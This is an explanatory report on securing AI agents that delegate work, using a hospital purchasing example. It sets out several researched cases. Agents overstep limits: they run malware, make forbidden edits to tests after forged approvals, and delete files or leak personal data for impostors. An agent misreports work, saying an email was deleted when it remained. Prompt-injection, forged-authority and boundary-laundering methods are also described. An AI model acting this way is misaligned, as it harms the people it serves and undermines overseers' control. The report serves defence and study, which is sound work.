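How much checking is worthwhile depends on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a February paper from Google DeepMind, argues that a delegator not only divides up work but also transfers authority and responsibility, and has to decide how far to trust the recipient. It lists eleven task characteristics that should affect these decisions, including how critical the task is, how easy the result is to verify and whether it is reversible.

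Reversibility is probably the most useful of these for setting limits. Tomašev and colleagues cite deleting a database as an irreversible task that calls for stricter controls than, say, drafting an email. Two months later, the PocketOS accident showed that reversibility also depends on the service. Railway's 48-hour delay made the same deletion reversible without making any agent more careful or any token's permissions narrower. A hospital could likewise order only from suppliers that accept cancellations within a day.

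The paper also draws on research into human organisations, where the "zone of indifference" is the range of instructions that employees carry out without questioning them. Tomašev and colleagues worry that AI agents have a wide zone, because a model generally complies unless a request clearly breaks a safety rule. In a long chain, each agent can then pass on a small misunderstanding without questioning it. "Gloves for the wards" might become "gloves" and then "the cheapest gloves", with no agent doing anything it would recognise as wrong.

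They recommend building agents that stop and question an ambiguous request or ask a person to confirm it. This addresses a problem that attenuation cannot solve, since an order for unsuitable gloves may be within the ordering subagent's authority. But it relies on the model's judgement, which a supplier's message might influence, so it would work better as an addition to enforced limits than as a replacement for them. Asking too many questions would also defeat the purpose of delegating.

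### Where the standards stand

Token exchange has been an approved standard since 2020, but most of the newer work on authority for agents is still in draft. Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and an individual's draft has no formal standing there, according to the notice on the workload proposal from Campbell and co-authors. The OAuth group has been widening its remit, and in May 2026 Shekh-Yusef proposed charter wording that covers automated agents acting for users, including agents that work across several organisations.

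In September, the group discussed how to make stolen tokens useless. Flanagan explains in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026) that many OAuth tokens work like cash, because anyone who has one can spend it. OAuth already has a way to tie a token to a secret key held by its rightful user, and the group considered another. Such a method would stop a thief from using the ordering subagent's token, but it wouldn't stop the subagent from misusing it. Flanagan cautions that a proposal doesn't become a standard just because the group discusses it.

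*Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, August 2026 draft) identifies fundamental mismatches between OAuth and what agents need, and proposes that the group develop new extensions. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Zhu, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) is more conservative and describes how to combine OAuth extensions for agents that act for users.

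Two unrelated proposals are both called AAuth, which makes it easy to misread claims about its progress:

- Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, proposes a new protocol through which agents obtain access to services. Dick Hardt edited the main OAuth 2.0 standard. His draft reached its eleventh revision on 25 September 2026 and remains an individual submission. According to Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, it now also contributes to work at the OpenID Foundation.
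- Rosenberg and White (2025), in *AAuth*, proposed an extension of OAuth for agents that people reach by telephone or text message, where the usual login page is not available. The draft expired in April 2026.

A hospital that needs to limit its agents now would do better to build on token exchange and write its own rules for narrowing their authority at each delegation than to wait for either.

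## Passing work and information across trust boundaries

Limits on a token restrict what an agent can do, but the text the agent reads still influences which permitted action it chooses. Suppose the supplier's agent offers the hospital's negotiator gloves for $4,800. It adds a link to the product page and, as in the earlier example, a note that the hospital's finance team has already approved the deal. By the time the ordering subagent acts, the offer has crossed four trust boundaries.

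### The route of one offer

The offer first crosses from one organisation to another. The two agents might use Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced in April 2025 for agents run by different organisations. Under A2A, an agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, operator, skills, address and the kind of login it requires. The negotiator reads the supplier's card, logs in and opens a task. The two agents then exchange messages about that task without seeing each other's memory or tools.

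A2A lets the agents find each other and gives them a common format. It doesn't establish that the supplier's agent may commit the supplier to a price, or that the gloves are in stock. The card may also be false. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) notes that forged cards can redirect an agent's choice of partner. An operator can sign its card, but the signature helps only if the negotiator checks it against a key it already has reason to trust.

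*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) distinguishes between authenticating a sender, verifying its claims and authorising its request. The supplier's agent could prove its identity and still have no evidence that the finance team approved anything.

The negotiator passes the link to the price-search subagent, which opens the product page, and the offer crosses from a web page to an agent. Ordinary web encryption shows which domain sent the page and that nobody altered it on the way. Neither A2A nor MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools, provides a way to check whether the page is true.

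Marketing cues on a page, such as endorsements, can sway an agent without giving it any instruction, so a filter that looks for hidden commands would not flag them. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) examines cues that make a shopping agent more likely to recommend a product. It measures each cue by its price-equivalent, the price increase that would cancel the cue's effect. If a "trusted by hospitals" badge had a price-equivalent of $200, the agent would be as likely to recommend gloves at $4,800 with the badge as at $4,600 without it.

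The price-search subagent reads the page through a tool, so the text also crosses from a tool to an agent. Under MCP, a server lists its tools and describes each one and its inputs. The harness calls a tool, and the server returns a result. A login can control who uses the server, but it doesn't verify what the server returns. The descriptions usually enter the model's context too, so a tool with a deceptive description can influence an agent that never calls it.

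Installed skills, which are packages of instructions and code for particular tasks, create a similar risk. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) reports 104 verified vulnerabilities across 11 agents, in which content from a skill reached a sensitive operation and caused observable harm. The main tests used permissive settings with nobody present to approve actions. Eight of the agents offered approval settings that covered 89 of the vulnerabilities, but 31 of those remained exploitable.

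Finally, the offer passes between agents inside the hospital. The negotiator reports to the purchasing agent, which instructs the ordering subagent. MCP does not govern this exchange, and a harness that passes text directly between its own agents does not need A2A. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes that messages between agents typically lack cryptographic authentication, and that agents often infer identity from the conversation or a description of roles. The supplier's note may therefore reach the ordering subagent as an "approved offer" in a message from the hospital's own purchasing agent.

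### Why models mistake data for instructions

A language model receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens and generates text that continues it. Here, that sequence contains the hospital's rules, Asha's request, the product page and the supplier's message. The harness marks where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts priority over others. But prompt injection can still work, because the marks are only more tokens in the sequence and the priority is a learned tendency that unusual wording can overcome.

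Databases once had a similar weakness, because programs pasted users' text into database commands. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the text separately, so the database never interpreted the text as a command. A language model has no separate input for such text. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues therefore call prompt injection a structural feature of these systems, not a bug that developers can fix.

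An agent can't ignore every outside instruction, either. If the supplier's message politely asks the negotiator to quote a reference number in its reply and to reveal the hospital's highest acceptable price, the negotiator should quote the number but refuse to reveal the price. It can tell which request to follow only by knowing what Asha wants.

Training has made the attack harder. In a public competition, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and about 3.2% of the attempts succeeded (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). Every model failed at least sometimes, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

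A rate of 0.5% is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and some attacks never work on a given model. Still, a supplier's agent that can send unlimited messages has a clear advantage.

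In November 2025, the security company AppOmni described how a planted instruction could spread between ServiceNow's Now Assist agents. ServiceNow sells software for managing workplace requests, and its agents could discover and recruit one another. A user with few permissions could hide an instruction in a record. When a more privileged employee asked an agent to process that record, the agent could recruit a more powerful agent to copy or change other records. The second agent acted with the employee's permissions, making it a confused deputy.

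AppOmni found that the attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on. The default settings placed agents in the same team and made them discoverable. ServiceNow confirmed that the agents were behaving as designed and clarified its documentation. Customers could reduce the risk by separating agents into teams and requiring a person to supervise the powerful ones. AppOmni showed that the attack was possible in a real product but did not report any attacker using it.

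### Do models obey other agents more readily than people?

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that they do. It tested whether agents built on 18 models from 2024 and 2025 could be made to run malware on a test computer. The malicious request came directly from a user, from a planted document, or from another agent that had read the planted document.

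Of 18 models, 17 (94.4%) ran malware at least once when the user asked, 15 (83.3%) when they read a document containing the command, and all 18 when another agent passed on the command. A version of Llama 4 resisted the user and the document but complied with the other agent. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

These percentages are shares of models, not of successful attacks. The researchers tried six versions of the malicious prompt, up to three times each, and called a model vulnerable if any run succeeded. A model that failed once in 18 runs counted the same as one that failed every time. By this measure, the number of models that obeyed a user and the number that obeyed another agent differ by one.

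The content of the requests also differed. Users and documents delivered the command with manipulative text that urged the model to ignore what it knew or to act immediately, which may have made some models suspicious. The other agent passed on the bare command to an agent whose only role was to carry out such instructions. A fairer test would send the same bare command to the same agent, once from a person and once from another agent.

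A smaller test in the same paper had a contrary result. Lupinacci and colleagues gave three of the models a tool meant only to check whether a computer responded on a network. The attack still worked when it came through a user or a document, but it failed when it came through another agent, because the receiving agent extracted the network address and dropped the rest. With a tool that had more options, the attack worked on all three models again, even when the request came from an agent. The tool's options seem to have mattered at least as much as the sender.

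In *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated several effects that earlier tests had combined. They wrote 30 harmful requests and reworded each as routine work. For example, a transfer to an attacker became a vendor payment. A planner agent turned the reworded requests into steps, and an executor agent received the steps either as an ordinary message or with a statement that the planner had validated and approved the task. Each model was tested on every request three times in each condition. The table shows the share of responses that an AI judge classified as compliant.

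| Executor model | Openly harmful request | Reworded as routine work | Planner's output as an ordinary message | Planner's output with a statement of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 64.4% | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.9% | 23.3% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 35.6% | 50.0% | 41.1% | 56.7% |

The statement of approval raised compliance by 11 points for Gemini and 16 for DeepSeek, made little difference to GPT-4o-mini, and lowered compliance by 17 points for Claude. Telling the executor to evaluate the task independently sharply reduced compliance. The planner often refused harmful requests, which protected the executor. When Claude Haiku was the planner and produced steps, GPT-4o-mini complied 78.6% of the time, more often than when it received the reworded request directly.

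The test used small models answering in text, without real tools. The AI judge counted 13 to 28 percentage points more compliance than two other judges, but the order of the conditions stayed the same, so the comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the individual rates.

*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each had to repair software that included a test no correct repair could pass, and its instructions forbade changing the test. In 104 runs, the model received a message that another agent had changed the test, with or without being punished for it. No model changed the test in any of these runs.

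In another 52 runs, a forged message claimed that someone with authority had approved the change. GPT-5.6 Sol made the forbidden edit twice, Gemini made it once and undid it on the next turn, and Claude Fable 5.1 never made it. Both of Sol's edits came in the seven runs where it had unrestricted editing tools. These counts are too small to rank the models, but they suggest that a false claim of authority is more dangerous than a bad example. Bad examples still shouldn't be dismissed, because most agents in Vaid's experiments copied a teammate's accepted cheat. Zhang's explicit ban on changing the test may explain some of the difference between Zhang's results and Vaid's.

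Orchestrators can also trust their subagents too much. Mao and colleagues ran 16 combinations of orchestrator and harness on tasks in which one of four subagents had a harmful goal. When another subagent contradicted the harmful one, the orchestrator still acted on the harmful advice an average of 72.0% of the time. This happened in only 760 of the 27,826 valid runs, because contradictions were uncommon. When the orchestrator consulted all four subagents, a safer answer was available 84.0% of the time but decided the outcome only 25.0% of the time.

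Labels influenced these choices. Swapping the labels that showed whether a subagent belonged to the orchestrator's own model family made the orchestrator obtain the harmful response nearly three times as often. Hiding the labels was the most consistent of the three defences tested. The hospital's harness could likewise remove brand names from subagents' reports while recording which agent wrote each one.

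In a different set of tests, *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) found that agents acted on planted requests at similar rates regardless of the named sender. Overall, the evidence doesn't show that models generally obey agents more readily than people. A claim that someone has already approved the action seems more dangerous, at least for some models, and the supplier's note about the finance team is such a claim. The hospital's harness should check the finance team's own records for the approval and ignore any approval that arrives in a message.

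### Agents of Chaos

Tests with fixed tasks can miss failures that develop over days of conversation. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues gave six OpenClaw agents to a laboratory and invited people to try to break them, and twenty AI researchers took part over two weeks. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, persistent memory and access to Discord, a chat service. The agents had unrestricted use of the command line and could rewrite their own instructions.

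Each agent had an owner, the person who set it up and controlled it, and much of the study concerned requests from other people. The two Claude agents carried out most of the file and command-line tasks that a non-owner requested, including some with no apparent purpose. Another researcher told an agent called Ash that he urgently needed its help with a lost email. Ash gave him a list of 124 email records, most of them unrelated to him, and then the contents of nine emails.

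An agent called Jarvis refused when a non-owner asked directly for a Social Security number that was in its owner's email. When the non-owner asked for the emails themselves, Jarvis sent them with the Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details still in them.

One researcher impersonated Ash's owner by changing his display name on Discord. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and believed he was the owner. On his instructions, Ash deleted its memory and configuration files, changed its own name and gave him administrative access. The harness could have prevented this by checking the permanent ID, whatever the model concluded from the conversation.

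Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could edit the document and later added harmful instructions, some disguised as holidays with special rules. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal until Ash complied. Ash removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked.

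Shapira and colleagues describe seven further case studies:

| What people did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Asked Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it | Ash disabled its owner's local email set-up and reported success, but the email remained on the server |
| Told two agents to keep replying to each other | They continued for about an hour, and one set up a background process with no end date |
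| Asked agents to remember every conversation, then sent emails with large attachments | The memory files kept growing, and the email server stopped working after ten emails |
| Asked an agent running on Kimi K2.5 about politically sensitive subjects | The model provider's service repeatedly cut off the answers with an unexplained error |
| Pressed Ash to make amends for naming people without their consent | Ash deleted names from memory and agreed to leave the server, until its owner told it to stay |
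| Asked one agent to teach another how to download research papers | The agents worked out the differences between their machines and succeeded |
| Impersonated the owner and invented an emergency involving a named person | Ash sent the accusation to its whole mailing list |

The last of these happened after the two weeks had ended. In five other cases, the agents resisted or behaved better than the researchers expected. One refused to spread malicious instructions to other agents and rejected more than 14 attempts that used fake authority tags and role-play to obtain restricted technical content. Another refused to forge an email's sender, and Jarvis refused to alter stored emails directly. One agent warned another that a researcher was using the same suspicious approach on both.

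In the remaining case, two agents received an email from someone who claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over his Discord account. The agents were right to reject the email, but their reasoning was poor because they confirmed their decision by messaging the Discord account, and an impostor would have given the same reply.

A case study can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens. The researchers looked for failures, did not document every unsuccessful attempt, and changed their approach until something worked. Several people tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The results also don't support a comparison of the two models, because people tested the agents in different ways.

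The researchers also let untrusted people talk to the agents directly, which OpenClaw's developers advise against, and gave the agents more access than the default settings do. Following the developers' advice would have prevented several of these failures. But many useful agents have to deal with strangers. The hospital's negotiator, for example, can't do its job without talking to the supplier.

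### Leaks between the people an agent serves

The 124 email records and nine full emails were disclosed in a single conversation. Jarvis first listed six emails, but when the non-owner asked it to check its work, it returned all 18 conversations from the period. These figures show how much one leak can expose, but calculating a leakage rate would require a known number of comparable attempts, including those that failed.

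An agent that serves several people can leak their information because it has access to all of it while talking to any one of them. An instruction to keep the information separate depends on the model recognising who is asking, what that person is allowed to know and who else can see the reply. The agents in the study often got this wrong. One of them, Ash, promised to reply privately by email while posting about the secret in a public channel.

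Removing the access is more reliable. Starting a separate task for each request prevents these leaks if the harness gives each instance only one buyer's credentials, because the instance then cannot open other buyers' messages. Separate tasks also help to show who asked for what.

Jarvis's mistake is also a reason to check what leaves the system, not only what people ask for. A filter that looked for suspicious requests would probably have allowed "forward the emails". A conventional program could have removed bank account and Social Security numbers from the outgoing text, but it would miss some other kinds of secret, such as a patient's name in an ordinary sentence.

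### Defences that do not rely on the model's judgement

The hospital can narrow what crosses a boundary by requiring typed messages, in which each field accepts only one kind of value. An offer might contain a supplier number, a product code, a quantity, a price and a delivery date. A price field that accepts only numbers leaves almost no room for an instruction. The harness would reject anything that doesn't fit these fields, so the note about the finance team would never reach the ordering subagent.

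Typed messages can still contain false values, and a free-text field such as "product description" can still carry a prompt injection. Typed messages also limit what agents can negotiate. If a supplier wants to offer a discount for accepting two deliveries, the message format needs a field for it, or a person has to handle the offer.

Placeholders keep sensitive values from the model. The model might see only "account 1", and a conventional program would substitute the real bank details when it sends the payment. A supplier's message could not make the model reveal an account number it never received. The program must still check where it sends the real details. Otherwise, an attacker could get the model to put "account 1" in a message to the wrong recipient, and the program would fill in the details.

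An agent can work out some hidden values from how they are used. Suppose a program holds the hospital's price limit and tells the negotiator only whether an offer is acceptable. The supplier's agent could make a series of offers and see which ones the hospital rejects. If it knew the limit was a whole number of dollars from 1 to 8,192, it could find the exact figure with 13 offers by halving the range each time, because 2¹³ = 8,192. The program would therefore need to cap the number of offers as well as hide the limit.

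#### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that divides an agent's work between two models. A planning model writes a program from the user's request and descriptions of the tools. A second, quarantined model reads outside material but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the hospital's policies before every tool call.

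For the gloves, the planning model might write a program that does the following:

1. Collect offers and have the quarantined model extract the supplier, material, price and delivery date from each.
2. Discard any offer from an unapproved supplier or with delivery after Friday.
3. Order the cheapest remaining gloves if they cost at most $5,000.

If a product page contained an instruction to email the hospital's records to someone, the quarantined model might copy those words into a field. The planning model would never read them, and the program contains no step that sends records. An attacker could still put a false value in a field, so CaMeL also has policies. One policy might allow payment only to an account from the hospital's own list of suppliers.

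AgentDojo is a set of 97 ordinary tasks in email, banking, travel and workplace chat, with planted attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the CaMeL defence as stopping nearly all of the attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues report in the June 2025 version of their paper that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

#### Why the protection breaks between agents

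CaMeL was designed for one agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that giving it to every agent in a group doesn't protect the group. They built a system with an orchestrator, an agent that read a database and an agent that sent messages, all using CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database.

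The database agent and the orchestrator handled the planted text safely as data. But the orchestrator inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, and agents under CaMeL trust the requests they receive. The messaging agent's planning model treated the planted instruction as part of that request and added a step that sent the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering".

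They also prove that the weakness is general. In any such hierarchy with more than one agent and at least one untrusted tool, some request will put outside text into an agent's instructions. They assume that a user can ask any agent to use the result of one tool in its next request to another tool or agent.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and a set of named values, which that model cannot see. The purchasing agent could write "order the product in the variable called offer" and pass the supplier's text separately as that variable's value. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output and keeps the record of each value's origin as the value moves between agents.

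To test this, the researchers adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and ran 949 attacks against each model under each set-up. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
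| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Ordinary CaMeL had already removed most of the risk, and every attack that still succeeded used boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks without any defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this may reflect the particular attacks tested, since every leading model in the public competition failed against people who could adapt their attacks. This caution applies less to multi-CaMeL because its protection comes from its structure. That protection still depends on the interpreter working correctly, and the current interpreter can miss some indirect influences of outside data on a value.

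Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks from another test, AssetOpsBench, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two. The loss may shrink as models get better at writing plans, but even the strongest models' combined loss of about 14 points is serious for most businesses.

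Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before it saw any data. Asha's original agent could make a new plan when the usual supplier was delayed. Under CaMeL, the program can try another supplier only if the planning model anticipated the delay. In some failed tasks, a subagent couldn't find the requested data and returned something similar, and the parent's program continued without detecting the substitution. A subagent that returned vinyl gloves instead of nitrile could cause the same problem.

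Multi-CaMeL also lets an attacker use false data to determine which of the planned branches the program takes, so a supplier can still win the order by lying about its delivery date. The security proof covers only hierarchies in which each subagent has one parent, not agents that exchange messages freely. The hospital can still apply the principle to the supplier's agent by treating everything that agent sends as data rather than instructions.

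A purchase as simple as Asha's may not need the full design. The hospital could accept offers only through a typed form and have a conventional program check the supplier number against the approved list. These measures would have blocked the order from the unapproved supplier, but an approved supplier could still describe unsuitable gloves as suitable. To catch that, the hospital would have to compare the product code with a specification from someone other than the seller.

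## Keeping people able to review, stop and revoke

Limits and filters catch only the problems that somebody foresaw. For the rest, the hospital needs people who can review what an agent is about to do, stop it and withdraw its authority. This gets harder once the agent has created subagents.

### The cost of approving every action

The obvious way to keep people in charge is to have someone approve each action before it happens. Suppose an orchestrator creates five subagents, each of them creates five more, and each of those creates another five. The number of agents is then:

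1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156

If each agent takes 40 actions, the task involves 156 × 40 = 6,240 actions. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each would need 52 hours, which is more than a working week. At the same rate, Asha's purchasing agent and its three subagents would take 160 actions. Reviewing them would take 80 minutes, which is probably longer than she would need to order the gloves by phone.

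If only the riskiest 2% of the 6,240 actions go to a person, that leaves about 125 to review, or roughly an hour of work at 30 seconds each. This relies on accurate sorting. If ten of the actions are dangerous and the sorter picks out nine, the tenth goes ahead without review. A sorter that judges actions one at a time can also miss a danger that builds up over several of them, such as three orders that are each within the spending limit but together exceed it. The hardest cases may also need more than 30 seconds. At five minutes each, the same 125 actions would take more than ten hours.

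Reid and colleagues recommend letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending high-impact, irreversible, external or unusual ones to people. Some of these categories can be identified without subtle judgement. For example, a rule that a person must approve the first order from any new supplier would have caught the glove purchase.

They also recommend a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the system should slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Without such a limit, the reviewer has to read faster to keep up.

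### Approval fatigue

People who approve many actions soon stop reading them closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the coding agent in a study environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

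Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused it early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each request would reach 50 requests in 25 minutes, with nearly all of the 52 hours left.

Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of them (89%). Tired human reviewers caught only six that the automated check missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%.

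The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than Asha would be with the hospital's money. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because users who don't have to approve each action can leave its agent working for longer. False alarms matter as well, because an automated check could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything. At Gusto, a company that adopted auto mode, about 10% of sessions included at least one blocked action.

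Data from ordinary use are consistent with the experiment, though less conclusive. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that people aren't reading them. But 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the product to stop asking about command-line actions, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

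Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode included a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the automated check by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The check missed 12% of the attacks, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so these rates do not apply to everyday use. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

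People seem to pay more attention when they have something substantial to judge. When Claude presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time. In many of those cases the user probably just prefers another approach and sees no danger, but the rejections do show that people read plans. For the gloves, Asha could make two decisions instead of 160 by approving a one-page plan at the start and the final order at the end, with the product, supplier and price on one screen.

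### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise agents in their own work. It drew on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default.

New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

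Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more guidance. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions by cause and found that users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%), followed by cases where Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing harm was not among the common reasons listed. A rising interruption rate therefore shows that people are present, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous action in time.

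The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Someone who returns after 45 minutes can review the result but can no longer prevent what the agent did during that time.

For agents built by other companies, Anthropic looked at 998,481 individual uses of a tool:

| Finding | Share of tool uses |
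|---|---|
| The agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| A person appeared to be involved in some way | 73% |
| A person appeared to be involved, simplest tasks | 87% |
| A person appeared to be involved, most complex tasks | 67% |
| The action appeared irreversible | 0.8% |

Claude made these classifications, and it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the figures for involvement are upper bounds. Nearly half of the tool uses were in software engineering, where people can usually test and undo an agent's work. If 0.8% of the 6,240 actions in the earlier example were irreversible, a person could review those actions, about 50 in all, in 25 minutes. The share of irreversible actions could be much higher in purchasing.

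Claude also stopped itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps only when the model detects its own uncertainty, so an agent that mistakenly treated the supplier as approved would have no reason to ask.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would have them ask instead whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. The experiment on approval fatigue supports the objection to universal approval. Anthropic's alternative is harder to verify, because a hospital can count approvals but can't easily show that Asha was paying attention. It also requires that an intervention stops the agents.

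### Subagents that keep running

Stopping an agent does not necessarily stop the agents it created. In the tree of 156 agents, stopping only the orchestrator would leave 155 orphaned subagents, and stopping only one agent in the layer below it would leave 30. They may keep spending money and sending messages with nobody directing them or reading their reports. This is more likely in OpenClaw because it has no default time limit.

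Reid and colleagues recommend three remedies, which work best together. With recursive shutdown, an orchestrator that receives a stop signal passes it to its subagents, which pass it to theirs. This is quick, but if an agent in the tree has crashed or is stuck, the agents below it never receive the signal. It is safer for the harness to keep its own list of every agent in the task and stop them directly.

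A limited lifespan stops subagents that a stop signal fails to reach. A subagent could shut down at a fixed time, or when its parent stops renewing its permission to run. Suppose each parent must renew its children's permission every minute. If the orchestrator crashes, the layer below it stops within a minute, the next within two, and the last within three, so the delay grows with the depth of the tree. If the harness instead renewed every agent's permission until the task ended, all of them would stop within a minute of that point. However, if lifespans are short, a brief network failure could end legitimate work.

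Capping the number of agents, their spending and their requests to other services limits the damage if both of the other remedies fail. Each cap has to cover the whole task, because a limit of five subagents per parent still allows 156 agents with three levels of subagents.

None of this works on the supplier's agent, which only the supplier can shut down.

### How long a revoked token keeps working

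An agent's token may keep working after the hospital decides that the agent should lose its authority, because many services check tokens offline. They verify the login service's signature and the expiry time themselves, without checking with the login service that the token is still valid.

Suppose the ordering subagent receives a token that lasts 60 minutes, and Asha has it revoked at minute 10. The ordering system is not notified, so it accepts the token for another 50 minutes. Without notification, a token that lasts L minutes and is revoked t minutes after it was issued works for another L − t minutes. If revocation is equally likely at any moment during the token's lifetime, the average is L/2, or 30 minutes for this token.

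A five-minute token reduces the average to two and a half minutes and the maximum to five, but each agent then needs a new one 12 times an hour. The remaining option is to check online, with the ordering system asking the login service about the token before every action. For 156 agents that take their 6,240 actions in one hour, the choices compare like this:

| Method | Longest use after revocation | Requests to the login service in the hour |
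|---|---|---|
| 60-minute tokens, checked offline | 60 minutes | 156 |
| 5-minute tokens, checked offline | 5 minutes | 1,872 |
| 60-minute tokens, checked online | Until the next action | 6,396 |

Neither of the safer methods makes many requests by the standards of modern software. The greater concern is that both depend on the login service. If it fails, agents with five-minute tokens stop within five minutes, and agents whose tokens need an online check stop at once. A hospital could reasonably check tokens online for orders and payments, where a wrong action is expensive, and offline for reading catalogues.

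Revoking the original token also has to revoke every token derived from it. Token exchange doesn't ensure this, so the login service needs a list of the tokens it has issued for the task.

A lowered limit also has to interrupt agents that are already running. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company cuts its agent's limit for server hardware from $20,000 to $10,000 partway through a negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

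Some accidents happen too fast for even a perfect revocation system to stop. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and preventing it would have required a limit or a delay set beforehand.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, thieves took data from hundreds of companies using tokens that belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Drift itself did not misbehave, but it was connected to its customers' accounts on other services, including Salesforce, where companies keep records of their own customers.

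According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client note from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to other applications. They took data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* reports that up to 700 customers were affected.

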